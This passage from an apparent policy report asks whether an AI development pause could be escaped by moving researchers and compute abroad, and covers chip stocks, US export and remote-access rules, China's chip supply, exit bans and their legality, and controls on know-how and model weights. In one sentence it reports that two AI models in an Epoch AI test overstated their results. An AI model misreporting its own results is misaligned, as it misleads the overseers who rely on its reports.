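2. If the United States has 72 per cent and China 10, everyone else has 18.
3. Eighteen per cent of 17.1 million is about 3.1 million.

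The total in the first step may be too low. Epoch AI's work on smuggling, discussed below, implies a world stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025, which would leave about 4 million for the rest of the world.

Three million H100-equivalents is about 2.5 times the compute of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 1.2 million. (This is calculated from Epoch AI's figures for a Huawei site, which has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent as much as Colossus 2.) It is also a lot compared with a frontier training run. Companies don't publish the size of their current runs, but OpenAI's spending gives an idea. The company used about half its compute for research and development in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research and development compute went on experiments instead of final training runs. If that was still true in December 2025, final runs used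 less than about 440,000 H100-equivalents on average. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on compute in 2026, so that limit might now be 1.3 million, though a company can briefly exceed its average by putting other work aside.

These comparisons mix dates. The rest of the world's 3.1 million is a 2025 figure, while Colossus 2 was measured in November 2026, and AI compute is growing fast enough to make comparing the two misleading. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world AI compute has increased about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the world total would rise from 17.1 million at the end of 2025 to about 56 million a year later. If the United States took 78 per cent of the new chips and China 10 per cent, the rest of the world would gain 4.7 million and have nearly 8 million, more than six times as much as Colossus 2.

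But nearly all of these chips already have customers. They are spread over dozens of countries, and American companies own many of them. If emigrants could outbid the current users of one chip in ten, that would free about 800,000 H100-equivalents, spread across many data centres. If the most promising host country had a tenth of those, the newcomers there would get 80,000, about 5 per cent of what OpenAI was using a year earlier. With that many, a laboratory could do useful research and train a model that would have led the world in 2023, but it could not train a model larger than the best of 2026 by the same methods.

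### What American rules now allow

The United States controls who may buy AI chips even after they have left the country, because nearly all of them depend on American technology. It tightened the rules on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The change closes a gap that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in other countries. A foreign data centre now needs a licence to supply a "significant" amount of compute to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Services that only recommend products or videos are exempt.

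Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so an operator reaches the threshold with only about 760 of them, counted across all the data centres it runs as a single system. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

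The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion to China. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The rule deletes the unused Biden-era export category for model weights.

| Possible host | Licence to import advanced chips? | Licence for data centres abroad to serve its companies? |
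|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes, above the threshold |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Yes | No |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes, unless the buyer is American | No |
| European Union, United Kingdom, Canada | Generally no | No |

These rules are meant to hold back China, and would do little to stop AI researchers and companies from moving to friendly countries. If 50 engineers left San Francisco during a pause and founded a company in Toronto, the company could buy Nvidia chips without a licence and rent more in Norway. An American company could ship its own chips to Malaysia by filing at most a report, unless the pause law said otherwise. But the new rule requires data centres around the world to investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. A government could use these checks to deny compute to emigrants by adding laboratories that do the forbidden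 work to the list of customers who need a licence.

### China

China has more AI compute than any other country outside the United States, but its developers could use far more than they have. Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, and its best current chip has about half the speed of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, which is under 4 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expects from Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it working. It has drawn on stockpiles of foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

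The Council on Foreign Relations is even more pessimistic about Huawei, and argues that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire 2026 output. Both agree that Huawei can't soon supply a Chinese industry as large as the American one.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, uses 170 megawatts and cost an estimated $6.4 billion. It should have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 920 for OpenAI's fleet in late 2025. China has enough electricity to make up for weak chips by running more of them, but it has to manufacture them first.

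Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China. Analysts at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis give a higher figure. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, which would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of compute to power. Their figure includes most of 2026, so the two estimates may not conflict.

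How much these numbers matter for a pause depends on what they are compared with. The middle estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 3 per cent of the world's compute, so export controls kept the great majority of chips out of China despite enormous demand. But it is also slightly more than SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. One laboratory with all the smuggled chips would have been at the frontier, but many buyers shared them.

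Legal imports could increase China's compute faster than smuggling or Huawei's chips. The United States now licenses some sales to China of the H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. So far the Chinese government has held back these imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

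An American pause could make these licences easier to get. Exporters are supposed to sell to China only if American customers do not lose supply as a result, although the Institute for Progress notes that the rule includes no method for judging this. If American companies bought fewer chips during a pause, almost any sale to China would pass the test. To prevent this, Congress or the Commerce Department would have to replace the test before a pause began.

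*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares compute in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. It projects that with looser controls, the American advantage would peak at 7 to 1 in 2027 and fall to between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 by 2030. With strict, well-enforced controls, the advantage would reach 12 to 1 in 2027 and be between 5 to 1 and 17 to 1 by 2030, depending on how fast China's chip industry grew. Rhodium expects an outcome between these two scenarios.

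An engineer who returned to Beijing during an American pause would therefore join a company that was already rationing compute among its staff. The engineer's know-how might help the company more than the extra labor would, since a technique that cuts the compute needed for a training run by a fifth is most useful to a company that can't buy more chips.

### The Gulf, Southeast Asia, Europe and Canada

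**The Gulf states** have money, land, cheap energy and governments that want AI companies. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Together these would equal about 170,000 H100s, twice the size of Huawei's site at Horinger. Abu Dhabi has also planned a 5-gigawatt campus, which could eventually hold several million H100-equivalents. But OpenAI and other American companies are among the intended users, and every shipment needs an American licence. The US government could stop either project from growing within days, though it could not switch off the chips already there. War is another risk. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment.

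In **Southeast Asia**, the new American rule has disrupted an industry that grew partly by renting chips to Chinese companies. According to Rhodium, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies from the region on its Entity List on 23 November, which cuts them off from American technology. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four countries there, and that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. A well-funded group of emigrants might find machines to rent there sooner than anywhere else, since the remote-access rule would not apply to a company based in London, for example. The group might have trouble getting more machines once those were all in use.

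**Europe** has the most researchers of the four regions and faces the fewest restrictions on buying chips, but it lacks large sites. Its leading public supercomputer, Jupiter in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and the European Commission's planned "gigafactories" would have around 100,000 chips each. A site with a million H100-equivalents would need about 1.1 gigawatts at the efficiency of OpenAI's fleet in 2025, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* suggests the Nordic countries for their hydropower, France for its nuclear plants, and Spain and Portugal for their sun. It also suggests former industrial sites in Germany and Poland, some of which already have gigawatt grid connections that could save years of waiting for new ones.

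The forecast assumes that chip factories are already working close to their limit, so more chips for Europe would mean fewer for others. This would change if a pause cut American orders. Europe would also have some leverage if the US threatened to cut off its chip supply, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

**Canada** would be the easiest move for an American engineer. It has cheap hydropower and a strong research community, and it needs no licences for most chips. Its government committed two billion Canadian dollars to AI computing in 2024, which is less than a third of the estimated cost of Horinger even before converting the currency. Electricity is also scarcer than it looks, because the Quebec government must approve any new connection of 5 megawatts or more. Canada is also the country least able to ignore an American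 request to keep frontier training out.

All four regions rely on Nvidia or other American chip designers, so the United States could limit the chips each one receives. Huawei can't meet demand in China, so none of the four could turn to it instead.

### Why a host might need fewer chips

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, a model that takes 800,000 H100-equivalents to train today would take 400,000 in eight months and 100,000 in two years. The two-year figure would be about 29,000 at the fast end of the range and 240,000 at the slow end.

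A pause that stopped only the largest training runs would not keep today's frontier out of reach of smaller laboratories for long. But there are two reasons to expect AI methods to improve more slowly during a pause than in the past. A pause that also covered research would cut off the supply of American discoveries. The gains from new methods also seem to depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the improvement to a few changes that help large models much more than small ones, and concludes that progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed. If so, a laboratory with 50,000 chips would gain less from new methods than the averages imply.

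Small experiments need so few chips that researchers who emigrated could invent methods and keep up their skills even in a country with little computing power. But frontier companies run huge numbers of these experiments. The half of OpenAI's computing power used for research was nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025, and most of that was probably for experiments. Ideas that work in small tests also often fail in large models. A laboratory without large computing clusters could publish or sell its discoveries, but it would not find out which of them mattered for frontier models.

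Host countries would gain most from a long pause. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In a six-month pause, a host could only rearrange the chips it already had. In a three-year pause, it could build a site as large as Colossus 2, if it could buy the chips. The American record might not rise in the meantime, so the host would have a fixed amount of compute to match. But the United States would probably have a year or more of warning that such a site was being built, since even Epoch AI, using satellite images and building permits, has listed 86 sites with about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute.

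### When AI does the research

The value of a researcher who emigrates depends on how much of the research people still do. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, so the exact number is not very reliable, but rating error alone is unlikely to explain such a large change in six months.

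Researchers who work by directing copies of an AI model need chips and the model's weights. An engineer who directs 50 copies of an unreleased Claude in San Francisco can't take them to Paris, and would have to use models on public sale or Chinese ones whose weights anyone can download. Those models are some months behind the unreleased one, and each copy uses chips that the new laboratory also needs for its experiments. In the earlier worked example of leakage, researchers and compute had equal weight, and ten arrivals raised the destination's output by 41 per cent. If the weight of researchers fell from a half to a quarter and compute made up the difference, the same ten people would raise output by only 19 per cent.

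AI still can't do some important things alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of invention.

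Anthropic's figure and Epoch AI's test are compatible if AI has taken over much of the routine work while people still supply most of the new ideas. In that case, average engineers matter less to a foreign lab than they did a year ago, and the few people who devise new methods may matter more, because AI can carry out their ideas quickly. A host country would need compute to benefit from either kind of recruit.

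If AI also comes to supply research ideas, stolen weights would be a bigger worry than emigrating researchers. A thief who copied a paused company's best model would have the equivalent of a large research staff, limited only by the number of chips available to run it. With the stolen model and 80,000 H100-equivalents, a host country that had attracted no American researchers might do more frontier work than one that had hired 300 of them but had only public models.

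## Bans on leaving the country

A government that paused AI development could also try to stop its researchers from going abroad. It could issue exit bans, which forbid named people to leave the country, or make a larger group ask permission before every trip abroad. China reportedly does both to some people who work on AI. It has not paused AI development, and its purpose is to protect its technology while its companies catch up with the United States. Engineers who can't leave China can still do frontier work there, but an American engineer under both a pause and an exit ban could not legally do it anywhere, and so would have more reason to try to leave.

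### How China's travel limits reached AI companies

China restricted some people's travel long before AI became important. According to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), senior officials and state executives with access to confidential information have long faced curbs on private trips, and by 2023 civil servants and staff of state-linked companies faced tighter curbs.

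Almost everything known about travel restrictions at private AI companies comes from unnamed sources. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had warned leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against visiting the United States. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, the officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, American companies might acquire valuable technology, or American authorities might detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

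DeepSeek's staff faced a stricter rule at about the same time. Insiders said employees who worked on its models had to hand in their passports. NDTV, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports, mainly of research and development staff. The Decoder could not establish how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees at the time were affected, or whether the company or the state had ordered the rule.

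If Bloomberg's sources are right, by May 2026 government agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad (*China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*). Some private-sector engineers had previously only had to report their travel plans. Officials chose people based on their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that the industry ministry did not respond to a request for comment and that Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's account.

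On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the husbands, wives and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval to leave China, even for short trips. Two sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about this, and Beijing planned to add more people over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, adds that this was not a blanket ban, and that nobody outside the government knew whether it covered every listed person's family. Relatives were probably included because someone allowed to attend a conference is less likely to stay abroad if their family is still in China.

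The lists probably exist. Several news organisations have reported similar controls, and in March Chinese officials reportedly barred the two Manus founders from leaving the country. But the two most detailed reports come from one agency and rely on anonymous sources, and no published data show how many people need approval or how often officials refuse it.

### What Order No. 841 allows

The official evidence is firmer. On 31 July 2026 China announced State Council Order No. 841, a cabinet regulation that took effect on 15 September. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) lists the regulation's aims as orderly border management, the protection of travellers' rights, and national sovereignty, security and development. Much of the regulation covers ordinary matters such as false visa applications and the agencies that arrange travel documents. Article 4 gives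 three grounds for an exit ban, shown in the table as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

| Ground for a ban | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
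| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years after the person returns |
| Breaking rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No fixed limit |

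The rule on technology matters most for AI engineers. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) points out that this is the only rule without a time limit, so a ban could continue even after the information it was meant to protect is no longer secret.

Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban and how to challenge it. The authority may skip the notice if telling the person could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could use this exception in many technology cases, since they justify the bans on security grounds. People already often learn they are under a Chinese exit ban only when they try to travel, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026).

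Chinese officials say the order is aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator told the public that ordinary travellers had nothing to fear. The human-rights group Safeguard Defenders is more sceptical. It counted about 136,000 court verdicts that imposed exit bans in 2025 and found a tenfold rise in such restrictions over five years. Many of these verdicts presumably concern debts and other private disputes, so the figure shows more about how routine exit bans have become in China than about AI.

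### Approval lists and the letter of the law

Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, interpret the technology rule as letting officials ban someone from leaving the country only if that person has broken a relevant rule and may thereby endanger industrial or technological security. They don't consider a person's occupation or employer sufficient grounds. Bloomberg's sources, by contrast, describe a list of people whom officials consider important, whether or not they have broken any rule.

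The two accounts are compatible if the approval lists do not depend on Article 4. In discussing public officials, Song and Guan distinguish between a workplace requirement to get permission for trips and an exit ban that border officers enforce. The lists for AI staff may be closer to the workplace requirement. An engineer who travelled without approval might get through the airport, but would risk their career and perhaps a formal exit ban.

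Officials also have wider powers under the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013. It lets State Council departments stop a citizen from leaving if that person might endanger national security or interests, even without a breach of export rules. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note by a Japanese trade-control centre, describes the new order as a clear legal basis for bans on that broader ground too. Song and Guan's reading fits the wording of the technology rule better, but it offers limited protection, because officials could apparently stop the Manus founders six months before the order took effect. Shen Yu-chung, a Taiwanese official responsible for China policy, told Reuters that the new rules "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal foundation. However, the 2013 law did provide some foundation, and Taiwan's government has its own reasons to criticise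 Beijing.

Even on the narrow reading, an engineer could easily break a rule. Song and Guan warn that using cloud storage, remote access or portable devices, or even having a conversation, might count as transferring controlled technology. They advise companies to look closely at any employee who plans to join a competitor abroad. Someone leaving for a foreign AI laboratory would find it very hard to prove that they were taking no controlled technology with them.

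### Taiwan and South Korea

The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues in *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* that democracies should keep their researchers with better funding, a sense of civic purpose and carefully designed security rules, rather than copy China's controls. Two Asian democracies already go a little further than the institute recommends because they fear losing chip technology to China.

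Taiwan changed its law on relations with mainland China in 2022. People who work on what the government classes as "national core key technologies" now need official approval to visit the mainland if the state pays for enough of the work. The requirement lasts for three years after they leave the job. Anyone who goes without approval can be fined between two and ten million Taiwanese dollars, roughly 60,000 to 300,000 American dollars. The first list, published in December 2023, had 22 technologies, including the manufacture of chips at 14 nanometres or below.

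The rule is much narrower than a ban on leaving because it covers only one destination. The engineer can still fly to Tokyo or San Francisco without asking permission. The rule also rests on a bargain in which the state paid for the research and, in return, restricts the engineer's travel. Most American frontier researchers work with private money, so the US government could not make the same argument. Under a pause, it would also have to worry about more destinations, including friendly countries that had not joined.

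South Korea mostly relies on restricting specialists' job moves and monitoring their travel. Under a 2022 law on strategic industries, companies can ask the government to designate key specialists, and can sign contracts with them that restrict moves to foreign competitors. If a company fears that a designated specialist will take technology abroad, it can ask for the person's entry and exit records. These records show where the person has gone but don't prevent them from leaving.

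Courts can also enforce such contracts too late. In early 2024 a Seoul court ordered a former SK hynix engineer to stop working for the American chipmaker Micron or pay ten million won, about 7,500 dollars, for each day of violation. The engineer had left SK hynix in 2022, and by the time of the ruling the promise not to join a competitor had only about five months left.

### The Soviet exit tax

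A government can also charge people for leaving. In August 1972 the Soviet Union began requiring emigrants with a higher education to repay the cost of that education. The tax fell mainly on Jews who wanted to move to Israel. It ranged from several thousand roubles to well over 10,000, when the average wage was about 130 roubles a month.

Within weeks, US Senator Henry Jackson responded by proposing to deny normal trade terms to communist countries that prevented emigration or charged more than a nominal tax for it. The Soviet government stopped collecting its tax in the spring of 1973, while Congress was still debating the proposal. The proposal became law in January 1975 as the Jackson–Vanik amendment, and the Soviet government then rejected the trade agreement that depended on it. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, before rising to a new peak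 in 1979. Foreign pressure could therefore end a particular tax, but it didn't reliably make leaving easier.

An exit tax would be even less suitable for AI researchers. A Soviet physicist could rarely pay the Soviet tax without help from abroad, but a foreign laboratory could pay an AI researcher's tax as a hiring cost, as it could the American visa fee. A tax large enough to deter such an employer would effectively ban everyone without one from leaving. If the United States adopted an exit tax, it would also be doing something it spent years punishing the Soviet Union for.

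### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty on those rights, gives everyone the freedom to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. Any restriction must also respect the other rights in the treaty.

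The committee that monitors the treaty explained the necessity test in 1999. A restriction must serve one of the permitted aims, be the least intrusive way to achieve it, and be proportionate to the interest at stake. For example, a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because that person knows state secrets. The case of AI researchers is similar, so knowing how to train a frontier model would presumably not be enough to keep an engineer in the country either. The government would need to show why that particular engineer's departure was dangerous and why milder measures would fail.

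China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992, but declared that the covenant's main provisions do not by themselves create rights people can enforce in American courts. An American engineer challenging a ban on leaving would therefore have to rely mainly on the Constitution.

### Could an American ban survive in court?

Federal law generally forbids American citizens to leave the country without a valid passport, so the obvious legal way to stop someone from leaving is to refuse or revoke their passport. The Supreme Court has limited this power, but less than many Americans might expect.

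In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four for the artist Rockwell Kent, who had been refused a passport by the State Department because of his alleged communist sympathies. The Court held that the right to travel is part of the liberty protected by the Fifth Amendment, and that Congress had not authorised the department to refuse passports because of people's beliefs and associations. It did not decide whether Congress could have done so. Six years later, in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State*, the Court struck down a law that denied passports to members of communist organisations. It found the law too broad because it applied to members regardless of what they knew or intended, or where they wanted to go.

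In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), by contrast, the Court sided with the government by seven votes to two. Philip Agee, a former Central Intelligence Agency officer, was travelling abroad and exposing the agency's agents. The State Department revoked his passport under a regulation about activities likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. The Court said the government may limit the freedom to travel abroad for reasons of national security, and it accepted the regulation although Congress had never explicitly granted this power.

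Federal appeals courts have since upheld two laws that restrict passports for much more ordinary reasons. One denies passports to parents who owe more than $2,500 in child support, and the other lets the State Department revoke the passports of people with large tax debts. But unlike a researcher who had obeyed the pause, the people these laws cover have failed to meet a legal duty, and they can usually get their passports back by paying what they owe.

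The outcome would therefore depend on how the government designed the ban. If Congress cancelled the passports of all 3,000 people in the earlier example who know how to build frontier models, the law would probably fail in court. It would resemble the law in *Aptheker* because it would stop an engineer from visiting a grandmother in Ireland as well as from joining a laboratory in Abu Dhabi. A judge would also ask why the government could not forbid the work abroad but allow the travel.

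A narrower measure would have a much better chance in court. For example, officials could hold a hearing and then revoke the passport of an engineer who had signed a contract to train larger models in a country without a pause, for as long as the pause at home lasted. This would be close to *Agee*, because the government would be acting on one person's planned conduct. If Congress had already found that such work could cause a catastrophe, courts would be reluctant to contradict it. But evidence would be hard to get, because an engineer who intended to leave could say nothing, take a holiday in London and accept the job there.

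Foreign nationals would have less protection in one respect. Federal regulations let officials stop a foreigner from leaving if they judge the departure harmful to American interests, though the person can ask for a hearing. In 1950, the United States used this kind of power to stop Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology whom the authorities suspected of communism, from leaving, and it kept him under surveillance for five years. A government that did this today to hundreds of Chinese, Indian and British engineers would face protests from their governments. Holding these engineers would also be the hardest to justify, because the same government can normally make them leave if they lose their jobs.

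### Could a European ban survive?

European researchers would have stronger legal protection. Most European countries have accepted Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to leave and allows only restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society". In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for forbidding a former officer to travel abroad because he knew military secrets. The court reasoned that he could pass on what he knew without leaving the country or even meeting anyone, so the ban did little to protect the secrets.

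A pausing government would find this reasoning hard to answer if it worried only that know-how would spread. It would have a better argument if it wanted to stop the researcher from working for a laboratory abroad, since an engineer in Paris can't run a laboratory in Abu Dhabi by email as well as someone who is there. It would still have to show that controls on chips, or a law against working on frontier models abroad, were not enough.

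EU law gives further protection to people moving between member states. A member state can stop one of its citizens from going to another member state on security grounds only if that person's own conduct poses a genuine, present and serious threat. Deterring others is not a sufficient reason. If France alone paused AI development, it therefore could not impose a blanket ban on its AI researchers moving to Germany, and it would have to persuade Germany to pause as well.

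Britain is an exception because it has never ratified Protocol No. 4. Its government can refuse or withdraw a passport if it judges a person's activities to be against the public interest, although courts can review the decision. A British exit ban might therefore be easier to defend than a French one, but Britain would still have to justify it to other countries under Article 12 of the UN covenant, which it has ratified.

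### Do exit bans keep people in?

Strict exit bans can reduce emigration. About 207,000 people left East Germany for the West in 1961, the year it built the Berlin Wall, and about 21,000 in 1962. But East Germany enforced its ban with walls and armed guards, so its experience is weak evidence of what a democracy could achieve with passport rules. In the United States, border officers do not routinely check the passports of people leaving, and a researcher with two nationalities might leave on their second passport.

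There is hardly any evidence on how exit bans affect AI researchers. The conference counts show that top researchers with a Chinese first degree have become more likely to work in China. Most of that rise came before the reported controls on private companies, and all of it before the approval rule of May 2026, so better jobs and more laboratories there are a more likely explanation. Damien Ma of Carnegie China, whose group made one of those counts, thinks "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). No published count yet covers departures since the approval rule began.

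**People may leave before the ban reaches them.** Bloomberg suggests that the limits could force engineers with global ambitions to choose earlier in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. China would be worse off if engineers left at 23 who would otherwise have worked in Beijing until 35. East Germany offers some evidence of such early departures. About 19,000 people left in June 1961 and 30,000 in July, as rumours spread that the border would close.

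China announced Order No. 841 about six weeks before it took effect. Some Beijing residents discussed whether to get new passports before then, and an employee at an immigration agency in the city described a jump in enquiries about New Zealand, though New Zealand had also just widened its investor visa. These anecdotes are about the general public and don't show whether anyone left.

A pause that included a travel ban would give researchers the same incentive to leave early. At the ordinary rate of 2.3 per cent a year, about nine of 3,000 frontier researchers would leave the United States in six and a half weeks. If the prospect of a ban made them ten times as likely to go, nearly 90 would leave before it began. A president could avoid the rush by acting without warning under existing passport rules, but Congress would have to debate a new law in public, which would give researchers warning.

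**Researchers abroad may decide not to return.** Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* raises this objection to China's policy but gives no data. The objection is plausible because a Chinese researcher in California can no longer move home on a trial basis. If travel limits had deterred Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, from returning, China might have lost more than it gained by keeping several experienced engineers.

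In a hypothetical country, 60 leading researchers would leave each year and 40 would return. An exit ban stops 50 of the departures. If it also deters 20 of the returns and leads 30 students to go abroad before they become important enough to restrict, the country has no net gain in people. The quality of its researchers may also fall if the 30 students are unusually ambitious.

A pause would change this balance. Many more people than usual might leave, so a ban could prevent more departures, and the country would not need new frontier researchers until the pause ended. If the pause lasted a few months, the loss of returnees would hardly matter. Over several years, it could do lasting harm to the United States, which relies heavily on researchers from abroad. Students in India or China might choose another country if they thought that succeeding in America could mean losing the right to leave.

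**Researchers can share know-how abroad without leaving the country.** A researcher barred from leaving can still explain a training method by video call, send code or answer a visitor's questions. During a pause, a ban on leaving also wouldn't affect a company's foreign laboratories or stop rivals from using their own staff to catch up.

The police could at least arrest anyone who helped a foreign laboratory from home, if the law forbade such help. Qian's case suggests how long physical detention can delay a researcher's work for another country. The United States let him go in 1955, after five years, during talks with China over captured American airmen, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. His knowledge of American rockets had become less current in those five years, but he still knew how to build them and train others to build them.

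## Legal limits on sharing know-how and working for foreign developers

A government could let researchers leave but limit what they may share or whom they may work for abroad. The United States already has laws that do some of this. Most exist to protect company secrets or to hold back China, so they would have large gaps if an engineer moved to a friendly country to escape a pause.

### Deemed exports

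Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. If an engineer in California explains a restricted chip design to a Chinese colleague in the same office, their employer needs a licence, just as it would to send the design to Shanghai. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents (green card holders).

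Export law exempts published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results are ordinarily published and which the researchers haven't agreed to keep secret. A university group that plans to publish a new training method can discuss it with anybody. A frontier laboratory that keeps its methods secret can't use either exemption, but it seldom needs to, because the government's list of controlled technologies has no entry for methods of training AI models. As far as export law goes, a Chinese engineer at OpenAI can generally learn the company's methods without a licence, and an American engineer there can describe them to a laboratory in London.

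The Commerce Department can change these limits overnight for a single company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for all customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain partners, but only for Mythos 5. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

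The order had a shaky legal basis. Between 2009 and 2014 the department had issued three opinions that remote use of software is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. But the department had issued the order quickly. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that no other agency had reviewed it or had needed to.

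During a pause, the department could try to use a similar letter to control a company's unpublished training methods within a day. Foreign staff would then lose access to them, as would everyone abroad. A Chinese researcher who had moved to safety work would still need to know how the company trained its models, and might have little to do without a licence. Some foreign staff would probably go home, taking everything they had learned before the letter arrived.

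### Controls on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security created the only general control on weights in January 2025 and never enforced it. The control covered unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, which would take 100,000 H100 chips about a month. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law-firm summary, lists 18 foreign countries, including Britain, Canada and France, for which officials would normally have granted a licence. They would normally have refused one for any other country. Even if the control had survived, a company could therefore have expected permission to send its weights to London, unless the government changed that policy when a pause began.

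The control also left out any closed model weaker than the best model with public weights, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes. This exemption makes sense because a foreign laboratory has little reason to steal a model that is worse than one it can download for free. But if American companies had stopped improving their models while foreign developers kept publishing better ones, the control would gradually have stopped applying to the American models.

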